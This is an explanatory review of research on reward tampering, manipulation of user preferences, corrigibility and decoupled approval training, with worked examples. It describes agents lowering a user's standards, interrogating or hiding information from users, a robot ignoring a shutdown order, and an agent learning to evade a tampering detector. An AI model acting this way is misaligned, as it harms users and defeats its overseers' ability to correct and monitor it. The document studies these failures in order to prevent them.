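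Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much updating the reward model helps with errors present from the start. They trained a small language model, with 410 million parameters, against an even smaller reward model. A much larger reward model stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, they used the larger model to compare pairs of the language model's latest answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on the comparisons, and trained the language model against it.

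In the first round, which corresponds to a frozen reward model, the raters' score for the chatbot's answers collapsed to below zero as training moved the chatbot far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained whatever Wolf and colleagues tried.

The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the chatbot from its original state each round. When the chatbot instead continued from the previous round, further training did not correct the bad behavior it had learned, and its average score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds.

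This is good evidence that updating reduces exploitation, at least in small models, but the experiment could not show the drawbacks of updating, because the simulated raters had fixed standards that no answer could change. If the chatbot had lowered a real user's standards, a restart would erase its habits but would not restore her standards. Keeping all the old comparisons would probably help, because after four equal rounds three quarters of them would come from the first three rounds, and many would still reflect her earlier standards. But the old comparisons would also make the model slow to adjust to changes in her interests, such as taking up swimming.

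Suppose that in the coaching example, the frozen reward model gives a 9 to any plan full of technical terms, though such plans deserve a 2 by the user's own standards. Ten weeks of these plans are worth 20 to her, while ten weeks with a coach that lowers her standards are worth 32 by her original standards, so freezing does her more harm. If she could correct the flaw after three weeks and get honest plans for the other seven, she would have $3 \times 2 + 7 \times 6 = 48$, provided the coach didn't use the updates to shape her. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a developer who freezes the reward to prevent tampering needs some reason to think the reward model is accurate.

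A developer can also combine the two by updating the reward model at intervals and training the agent in each round only on the present model's scores. The agent is then not rewarded for making the next model give higher scores. Wolf and colleagues' procedure and much of the training of commercial chatbots take this form, so they roughly approximate a TI-ignoring agent. This approach doesn't address users who already reward bad behaviour, like the simulated gamblers who wanted encouragement, because the present reward model will have learned to reward that behaviour too.

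The approximation also fails if the developer compares several versions of the agent after a few updates and keeps the one with the highest ratings, because this selection acts like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

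## Can an agent learn what the user wants without being able to steer the answer?

A coaching agent that judges everything by the current reward function writes running plans until its user takes up swimming. It would serve her better by preparing for the switch. But then it has to plan for a reward function she hasn't set yet, and its actions may affect which one she sets. In theory, an agent with uninfluenceable learning can plan ahead this way and still have no reason to steer her.

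Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the idea with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The child earns 10 under the banker's reward function, $R_B$, and only 1 under the doctor's, $R_D$, so it does better if the answer is "banker". Whether it can do anything about this depends on what it knows about its parents:

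- If it knows that they agree, but not on what, it learns the same fact from either of them. The learning is uninfluenceable.
- If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it picks its own career by picking whom to ask. The learning is riggable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't favour a career by its choice of parent. The learning is unriggable, but the choice still decides the career whenever the parents disagree, so it isn't uninfluenceable.

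The formal definitions use a complete history $h$ of actions and observations, and a learning process that gives each reward function a probability $P(R \mid h)$. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $P(R \mid \mu)$, which depends only on the environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The world settles which reward function is right, and the history only helps the agent find out which world it is in. The process is unriggable if the average reward function

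$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise it is riggable.

Independent parents fail the stricter test because the mother may say "banker" while the father says "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain of $R_B$ while this world is still possible, so $R_B$ would have to be the right reward function there. By the same argument, a child who hears "doctor" from its father becomes certain of $R_D$, so $R_D$ would have to be the right reward function in the same world.

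Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same best behaviour. But the substitute's reward functions can be strange. For example, if the parents answer independently and both say "banker", the substitute reward function is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$, which penalizes success as a doctor.

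An agent can still have an incentive to manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The rewarded side is still equally likely to be white or black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule and then try to lose, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

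### Accepting a sure loss

Riggable learning has a worse consequence. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the agent one point under either reward function.

| | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher in both columns. But the child becomes a banker if it asks its mother and a doctor if it asks its father, so it compares 9 for asking its mother with 1 for asking its father. It asks its mother, giving up a point to get the easier goal.

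Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss of this kind when it follows its best policy. They also prove that, for every riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced without changing the structure of the process so that the best policy does accept a sure loss. A particular riggable agent may never accept one, but its learning process doesn't rule it out.

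### Feedback as evidence

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to treat what the user wants as a hidden fact. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The agent maximizes the expected total of $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is the intended reward, and uses the user's feedback $D$ as evidence about it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\Theta_* \mid D, S, A) \propto P(\Theta_*)\,P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A).$$

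The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability of this feedback if the user wanted $\Theta_*$ and the agent had done $A$. The likelihood accounts for the agent's actions, so feedback that the agent has altered is weaker evidence of what the user wants.

Suppose the fitness coach assigns a 20% chance to its user preferring gentle exercise, in which case a stroll is worth 9 to her and a hard plan is worth 3. Otherwise she wants to get fit, and a stroll is worth 3 and a hard plan 6. The coach tries a stroll, and she rates it 9. If nine in ten users who prefer gentle exercise would give that rating, and one in ten of the others would, the odds that she prefers gentle exercise rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%, and strolls are now the better choice.

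If the coach had first spent two weeks lowering her standards, she would probably have rated the stroll 9 whatever she originally wanted. The rating would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds would stay at 1:4. The coach would have lost points during those two weeks and made her rating useless as evidence of what she wanted.

The coach does have a reason to try the stroll without discouraging her first. Doing so loses 1.2 points on average in the first week, but what it learns raises the average value of each later week from 5.4 to 6.24.

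*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model of direct learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches a person act and infers what reward she is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a game between a human and a robot. A parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants, is drawn at random at the start and stays fixed, and only the human sees it. Both players then act, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

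In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, while if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 points to teach the robot what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach this way instead of doing the task as well as they can.

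The robot gains nothing by interfering with the lesson. If it hid the wire for the staples, she would make two paperclips whatever $\theta$ was, so the robot would learn nothing about $\theta$ from her choice.

Everitt and colleagues claim that a direct learning agent may have only one instrumental goal for the user's feedback, which is to make it more informative about the intended reward. They assume that the feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions, that the reward doesn't depend on the feedback, and that the feedback carries no information about how the world will develop. Under these assumptions, every path from the feedback to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, a direct learning agent that trusts the user goes to her as soon as possible to learn what she wants.

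These assumptions may fail with a real person. A woman who has told her coach that she loves running may run more to live up to it, so the coach could gain by getting her to say it. Her answers also help predict whether she will get up to run, which gives the coach a reason to seek information that has nothing to do with its task. The model also assumes a fixed $\Theta_*$. If the coach can change what she wants, the designer has to decide which of her wants the coach should learn about.

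Direct learning is also easy to program wrongly. A designer might have the agent make its best guess at $\Theta_*$ from the feedback so far and judge all future outcomes by that guess. Everitt and colleagues point out that this produces a TI-ignoring agent. When a direct learner imagines a possible future, it has to include what it would learn along the way.

### The reward she would have set

The other approach uses a counterfactual reward, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with a reward written on a note in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximize the reward that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that reward. If it is told to maximize the reward that will be there an hour from now, it can write its own. But if it is told to maximize the reward that *would have been* there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a new note.

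To apply this, the designer chooses a fixed safe policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which should influence the user as little as possible. The agent then maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is what actually happens and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that the user would have set by then if the agent had followed the safe policy.

Suppose the coach's safe policy is to send honest plans without any remarks about sports or standards. A pool opens near the user's office, and she would take up swimming after week five under this policy too. From week six, the counterfactual reward therefore gives a swimming plan 6 and a running plan 2. Five weeks of running followed by five of swimming earn 60. If the coach instead spent a point on remarks that kept her running, it would earn

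$$5 \times 6 - 1 + 5 \times 2 = 39.$$

This coach loses 21 points from the same remarks that gained the TI-considering coach 19. It can also prepare for the change by adding shoulder exercises in week four.

Now suppose the coach lowers the user's standards in the first two weeks. Under the safe policy her standards would not have fallen, so the counterfactual reward still gives each stroll a 3, however highly she rates it. The scheme again earns 32 points, compared with 60 for honest coaching. The same rule makes the coach follow a change that would have happened anyway and ignore one that it caused.

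Everitt and colleagues claim that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual reward function. This claim relies on the same three assumptions as their claim about TI-considering agents.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world based on the career example. They trained the agents with Q-learning. The money is one step north of the agent, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 points per step. An ordinary agent that asks nobody is scored by the average of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The scores below use the reward function she would have given.

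| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent can already predict the mother's answer, but it gets the banker's reward function only by asking, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second, it avoids its parents for the same reason that the robot mower avoided the owner of the tulips: it expects 4.9 points as long as nobody tells it what to do.

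### When the model of the user is wrong

A direct learning agent never observes $\Theta_*$, so it cannot learn from data how feedback depends on it, and the designer has to write the likelihood by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from the assumption that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. In their simulated navigation task, the robot served the human best when it assumed she was moderately rational. It learned nothing from her when it assumed she acted randomly. When it assumed she was perfectly rational, it could not distinguish between the many goals that would have led her along the same path.

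Everitt and colleagues note that this likelihood doesn't describe feedback that the agent has tampered with, because a manipulated user need not act rationally. The old incentive could return if a designer trains one model to predict the user's ratings and writes a separate rule that treats every rating as sincere. The coach can then predict that a discouraged user will rate strolls 9, and that it will take those ratings as evidence that she always wanted strolls. Its expected estimate depends on what it does to her, so its learning is riggable again.

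A wrong likelihood can also make the agent ignore real corrections. Suppose one user in twenty has a serious knee injury, and injured users complain of pain twenty times as often as the others. A complaint should then raise the probability of an injury from 5% to 51%. If the designer thought most complaints were excuses and assumed that injured users complain only twice as often, the probability rises to only about 10%, and the coach may tell the user to keep running.

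*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot's reward formula is wrong. The robot can choose an option worth 1 or a gamble worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the gamble at $2 + 52\theta$. This robot always gambles, since it expects either 2 or 54. Before the gamble is settled, the human can tell it to shut down, which would be worth 0. The robot treats her instruction as evidence about $\theta$, but its formula values the gamble above 0 whatever $\theta$ is, so it carries on. As a result, the human loses 50 points one time in twenty, and this average loss of 2.5 is more than she can gain in all the other cases.

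If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can earn 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the robot can take a route where the instruction never reaches it. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, because they are unlikely to get an entire prior and reward function right.

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues see the robot's independence as an advantage rather than a defect, because an agent that departs from a mistaken order can do better than one that always obeys. Carey accepts the theorem behind this, which assumes that the agent has the correct beliefs about $\theta$. But people mostly need a shutdown button when something in the agent has gone wrong, and the fault may be in its beliefs.

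*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes the case for separate protection further. It proves that no agent that maximizes a single stream of rewards can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. Its remedy is to put safety rewards strictly ahead of the task reward. The theorem's environments include an action that replaces all later rewards with a very high constant. A direct learner wouldn't value that constant, so the theorem doesn't seem to apply to it directly, but Carey's sign error still does.

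### Interrogating the user

Even with a perfect model of the user, the agent has a reason to get information out of her. Armstrong and colleagues' definition stops the agent from steering which reward it learns, but not from speeding up the learning by unpleasant means. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences.

In the coaching example, knowing for certain whether the user prefers gentle exercise would raise the average value of a week from 5.4 to 6.6, a gain of 12 points over ten weeks and 120 over a hundred. A coach with no other way to find out would be willing to annoy her by up to that many points. It might question her every night or read her diary. A longer horizon makes this worse because the coach has more weeks to use the answer.

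A direct learner should take her annoyance into account, because it aims to maximize what she values. How well this protects her depends on whether its model of her includes a dislike of being questioned or watched. If the designer described her preferences only in terms of exercise, the coach would give no weight to her patience or privacy.

An assistant that is learning about a user may also have a reason to hide information from her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistants that share the user's goals completely but can observe only part of the situation. They prove that if the user simply picks whatever has the best immediate outcome, the assistant may have to hide something from her to discover her preferences. For example, a coach might leave out how many calories two workouts burn, to see which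 one she would choose for pleasure. This reason disappears if she plays the assistance game optimally or if she can tell the assistant what she prefers, which is easy to allow. But Emmons and colleagues found another reason to hide information, which arises when full information would lead the user to make more mistakes.

### Choosing the safe policy

The counterfactual approach does not require writing a likelihood by hand. Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent can learn what the user would have done, provided that the way she sets rewards can be learned and is the same under both policies. A company could, for instance, send the safe plans to a random sample of its users and record how their goals change. This would show the average change, but the coach needs an estimate for one woman.

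The designer still has to choose the safe policy, and this choice can decide what the agent learns. In the career example, the agent can no longer choose which parent to ask. It pursues whatever the mother would say because Armstrong and colleagues made visiting her the safe policy. If they had chosen the father, the agent in the first row of the table would have collected the stethoscope.

Even a policy of doing nothing can lead the coach to send the wrong plans. Without a coach, the user might lose heart after three weeks and settle for strolls. The reward she would then set gives a stroll 9, so from week four the coach would send strolls to a woman who is in fact still keen to train. Honest plans seem a better choice, but they influence her too.

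The agent may also ignore a correction because the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose one of the coach's plans injures her knee, and she asks for gentle exercise. Under the safe policy, she would have stayed healthy and kept asking for hard runs. The coach will respond properly only if the reward function she would have set then already covers what to do about an injured knee. It will also ignore a new ambition that good coaching has given her. The longer the coach works with her, the more she may differ from the person she would have been under the safe policy, whose reward the coach is trying to predict.

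### The cost of computation

Finding the best strategies for two players with different information is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their game is exponentially easier than the general case because the human's only private information is $\theta$. Solving it can still take a lot of computation, and their solution assumes that the human and the robot have agreed on their strategies in advance. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by another exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational.

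In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the player's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan. A simulated player working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero's help, the player placed or broke 158 blocks, and together they completed 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player broke one block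 of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

This is good evidence that direct learning can work beyond toy problems. It doesn't test whether the method prevents user shaping, since each player has a fixed design and the assistant can't change which house counts as correct. Laidlaw and colleagues could also compute the true reward during training because they had a collection of finished houses, whereas the designer of a fitness coach has no comparable record of what people really want.

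### Letting people repair the learning process

Armstrong and colleagues expect that if people can modify a learning process while the agent runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent this, designers would have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But if they get the likelihood or the safe policy wrong, they will want to correct it later.

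Everitt and colleagues propose combining two approaches to deal with this. The agent uses uninfluenceable learning to plan for changes in what the user wants, but it ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process itself, just as a TI-ignoring agent ignores changes to its reward. If the developer of the coach finds that it dismisses complaints of pain, she can rewrite the likelihood, and the coach has no reason to stop her. She can also replace the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function, which turns the coach into an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

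The combination keeps the foresight of uninfluenceable learning and allows repairs, but someone has to notice that a repair is needed. The coach has no incentive to point out its error, and if it has explained away a user's complaints, the user may stop complaining. Training on actual outcomes could also undo the design, as it could with a TI-ignoring agent.

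## Does separating the rated action from the executed action help?

Decoupled approval changes which action each rating trains, and it doesn't need the hand-written likelihood or safe policy that uninfluenceable learning requires. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* for agents that can influence every channel through which people give them feedback.

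Suppose the fitness coach has two plans, an honest one that deserves a 6 and one that deserves a 4 but comes with a voucher for a free massage. The voucher puts the user in such a good mood that she adds 3 points to whatever she rates that Sunday. If she rates the plan she received, the voucher plan gets a 7 and beats the honest plan. Under decoupled approval, the coach draws two plans independently, sends her one and asks her to rate the other as a proposal. The honest plan now gets a 6 or a 9 and the voucher plan a 4 or a 7, depending on whether she received a voucher that week. She is equally likely to have received one whichever plan she rates, so the honest plan stays 2 points ahead on average.

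Separating the rated action from the executed action works because the user's good mood raises every rating by the same amount. It can fail if the coach makes her fonder of one kind of plan.

### Corrupt-feedback decision processes

Uesato and colleagues use a model that they developed together with a simulation platform, which Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe. The model is a Markov decision process with two additions. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ and also sends the user a query $K_t$. Her true answer is

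$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t),$$

but the agent receives

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

The corruption function $c$ depends on the state that follows the action, so the agent can distort an answer through its actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is always the action the agent has just taken.

The model also contains a true reward function, which defines the task and serves only to evaluate the agent. For a personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to her idealized preferences before any manipulation. Corruption is the difference between those preferences and the ones she reports. As with the fixed $\Theta_*$, the designer has to decide which of the user's preferences count.

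No learning method can cope with every corruption function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove this for ordinary rewards by comparing two worlds. In the first, the true reward of a state is $R(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent observes a corrupted version of it. In the second, the true reward is $1-R(s)$, and the corruption turns it back into $R(s)$ before distorting it in the same way. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If its true rewards over $t$ steps total $G$ in the first world, they total $t-G$ in the second.

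Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The highest possible total in the second world is then $t-m$. The agent falls short of the best policy by $M-G$ in the first world and by

$$(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$$

in the second. The two shortfalls add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Since $M-m$ is also the most that the worst policy could lose, even the best agent can at most halve the worst-case loss.

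Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell which reward is false, the one for showering or the lower one for baking cakes. Asking about other states doesn't help if all the answers are corrupt in a consistent way.

Treating rewards as evidence isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues describe a class of simple worlds with plenty of high rewards and at most two corrupt states. In these worlds, an agent that maximizes its expected true reward can still do almost as badly as possible because it never finds out which states are corrupt. Any guarantee therefore has to assume something about the corruption.

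### Approval and a constant offset

Uesato and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the user's feedback takes the form of approvals. Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Such a rating is an approval. It already accounts for the action's later consequences, so an agent trained on approvals can treat each step separately, with the discount factor $\gamma$ at zero. The approvals only need to rank the actions correctly, but the user has to know enough about the world to do that.

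The second assumption is that corruption adds the same amount to every answer:

$$c(s,k,d) = d + c_s.$$

The offset $c_s$ can be very large and vary between states, but it can't depend on the query. This assumption holds for an agent that presses a button to raise its score and for the coach with its massage voucher.

Approval alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. If the agent always asks about the action it has just taken, it learns to maximize

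$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{S_{t+1}} \mid s,a],$$

and an action that leads to a large offset can beat a better one.

### Why the corruption cancels

The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval repeats four steps:

1. The agent observes the state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from the same policy $\pi_\theta$, and carries out $a$.
3. The world passes to a state $s'$, which depends on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives $\tilde d = \delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$.
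4. It changes its policy by $\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

The last step is the REINFORCE update, with approval as the reward and the query in place of the executed action. Setting $k = a$ in the second step would give ordinary approval training.

In any given state, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

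The first term is what the agent would learn from honest feedback. In the second, $c_{s'}$ depends on the executed action and the gradient depends on the query. Because the agent draws the two independently, the second term is the product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

The second of these averages is zero, since

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

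The corruption therefore drops out of the average update, however large it is.

For example, suppose that honest work has an approval of 1, while tampering has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback.

| The agent carries out | It asks about | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Work | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

Ordinary training includes only the first and last rows, where work earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled training, if the agent carries out the tampering with probability $p$, a query about work earns $1+10p$ on average and a query about tampering earns $10p$. The query about work therefore earns 1 more for any $p$.

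The offsets still add noise. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of tampering and $p$ is one half, the updates to $\theta$ in the four rows are $-0.5\alpha$, $0$, $-5.5\alpha$ and $+5\alpha$. Their average, $-0.25\alpha$, is in the right direction but much smaller than either of the last two updates. An agent with large offsets may need many queries or small steps to learn reliably.

The user doesn't have to recognize tampering for the method to work. If she approved of pressing the score button exactly as much as she approved of honest work, the agent would have no reason to prefer either, though it might still press the button by accident. Uesato and colleagues consider it a major advantage that the method doesn't require detection, since people will often fail to spot tampering by a capable agent.

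### Update incentives and a failure of Q-learning

The proof concerns what each training step does. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, an algorithm has *aligned update incentives* if its average update never lowers the expected approval in any state. It has *aligned convergence incentives* if the policy eventually settles on the actions with the highest approval. An algorithm with aligned update incentives could still get stuck before reaching the best policy.

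Decoupled policy gradients provably have aligned update incentives when the policy is a mixture of two fixed strategies, as in the work-and-tampering example. They also provably converge to the best policy when expected approval is a concave function of the policy's parameters, because there are no lower peaks to get stuck on. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition.

Decoupled Q-learning estimates the approval of each action. At each step it independently draws an action to carry out and an action to ask about, usually choosing the one with the highest estimate in both cases. Uesato and colleagues found that it can still learn to tamper in the example above.

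The problem comes from how the policy changes over time. While the estimate for tampering is higher, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, so that estimate moves towards 10. Its occasional queries about work earn 11, so the estimate for work slowly rises until it exceeds the one for tampering. The agent then mostly works and mostly asks about work, but the feedback drops to 1, the estimate for work falls, and the agent goes back to tampering. At any moment, a query about work would earn more on average than one about tampering, but the agent asks about work most often when there is no offset.

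The remedy is to make each update larger in proportion to how unlikely the query was, so that periods of tampering change the estimate for work as much as periods of honest work do. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. They ran each learner 100 times with random starting estimates. The corrected version ranked work above tampering on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 without the correction and none for ordinary approval training. The policy-gradient version did so in 95 runs.

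This matters beyond Q-learning. Even if a developer draws the rated and executed actions independently at every step, changes in the agent's policy could still link them, so independent draws are not enough for some algorithms.

### When influence raises only one rating

Now suppose the tampering raises the user's approval of tampering by 10 points and doesn't change her opinion of honest work. The third row of the table falls from 11 to 1, and the others stay the same. A query about work earns 1 and a query about tampering earns $10p$, so tampering earns more once $p$ exceeds 0.1.

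With $\theta$ again as the log-odds of tampering, the average update is

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)(10p-1).$$

This is negative below $p = 0.1$, so training makes tampering rarer. Above 0.1, training makes tampering more common, which further raises the average feedback for tampering. Two agents with the same algorithm and user could therefore end up at opposite extremes because one started at 8% and the other at 12%.

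Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and consider the assumption of a constant offset too strong for many real settings. They suspect that weaker guarantees are possible if the agent rarely chooses these actions. The calculation supports this. It also shows that decoupling still helps, because ordinary training would reward this tampering at any value of $p$.

The threshold is lower when tampering has lasting effects. If each act of tampering affects the user's answers for ten steps, and the agent can't tell when she is affected, the probability that she is affected at a given step is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. This exceeds 0.1 once $p$ is above about 1%. If the change is permanent, even a very rare action will eventually affect every answer.

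Preference changes are often selective in this way. A good mood may make a user rate everything more generously, but a new taste, like Bob's for conspiracy theories, applies to particular things. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an assistant might persuade its user that the services it can easily automate matter most to her. This would raise her ratings for those services and probably lower them for others.

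The coach's scheme is selective in a different way. Lowering the user's standards raises her mark for a stroll from 3 to 9, while a hard plan would presumably still get about a 6. The discouraging plan that lowers her standards gets only a 4, so training on approval gives the coach no incentive to send it, with or without decoupling. But if something else has lowered her standards, such as a random run of discouraging plans, queries about strolls will get a 9. The coach will then learn to send strolls, even if the rated and executed plans are drawn independently.

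Everitt and colleagues also have a result on selective corruption, but they assume that the agent can learn a state's reward from other states. They point out that an ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing can contradict a falsely high reward there. If the agent instead receives reports about each state from several others, and at most $q$ of these reports are corrupt, a majority vote over more than $2q$ reports gives the true reward. A single report from a state known to be safe is also enough.

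For example, the coach could ask five users about the same plan if it had reason to think it had influenced at most two of them. It would not matter whether the influence raised all their marks or only those for strolls. But the users would need to want the same thing. Asking one user in five different weeks would fail if the coach had permanently changed her after the first week.

### Experiments with movable blocks

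Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval on REALab, a three-dimensional simulation that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. An agent that pushes, carries or throws one of the blocks changes the feedback it will read. Moving one block affects only the next reading, while moving the other shifts all later readings in the episode.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple 10. The agent has to stand on a sensor to unlock the room with the large apple, and collecting that apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. A network that had learned the task from the true rewards gave approval in place of a human supervisor, and it did not penalize tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the supervisor had written.

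| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
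| Trained on true rewards that it could not influence | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had no motive to tamper, so its 6% roughly measures how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate.

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came before decoupling was added. Training on approval one step at a time cut tampering from 78% to 18% or 26%, because the agent no longer gained by walking across the room to reach the blocks. The agent gathered apples until its route happened to pass a block, then picked the block up or threw it. The approval agents also benefited from a supervisor that already knew how to do the task. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. It clearly raised the score for Q-learning, but the gain of 0.3 for policy gradients is too small to mean much, because scores varied by up to a point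 between the two runs of each agent.

The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to recognize tampering, and it caught every case when tested on an agent that had not trained against it. They then used it to penalize an agent during training and to end the episode when it detected tampering with high confidence. That agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of episodes. A developer who saw the detector stop flagging tampering could have concluded that the agent had stopped tampering.

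In another task, the supervisor was trained to disapprove of tampering, and no agent trained on approval tampered in more than 3% of episodes. Decoupling made no visible difference there. This suggests that decoupling matters most when the supervisor cannot recognize tampering, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small worlds at random, each with ten states and four actions, and made the offsets larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the supervisor's true score. Policy gradients succeeded in all the worlds with decoupling and in 35% without it. These worlds exactly satisfy the proof's assumption of a constant offset, so the results mainly confirm that its conclusion holds in practical training runs.

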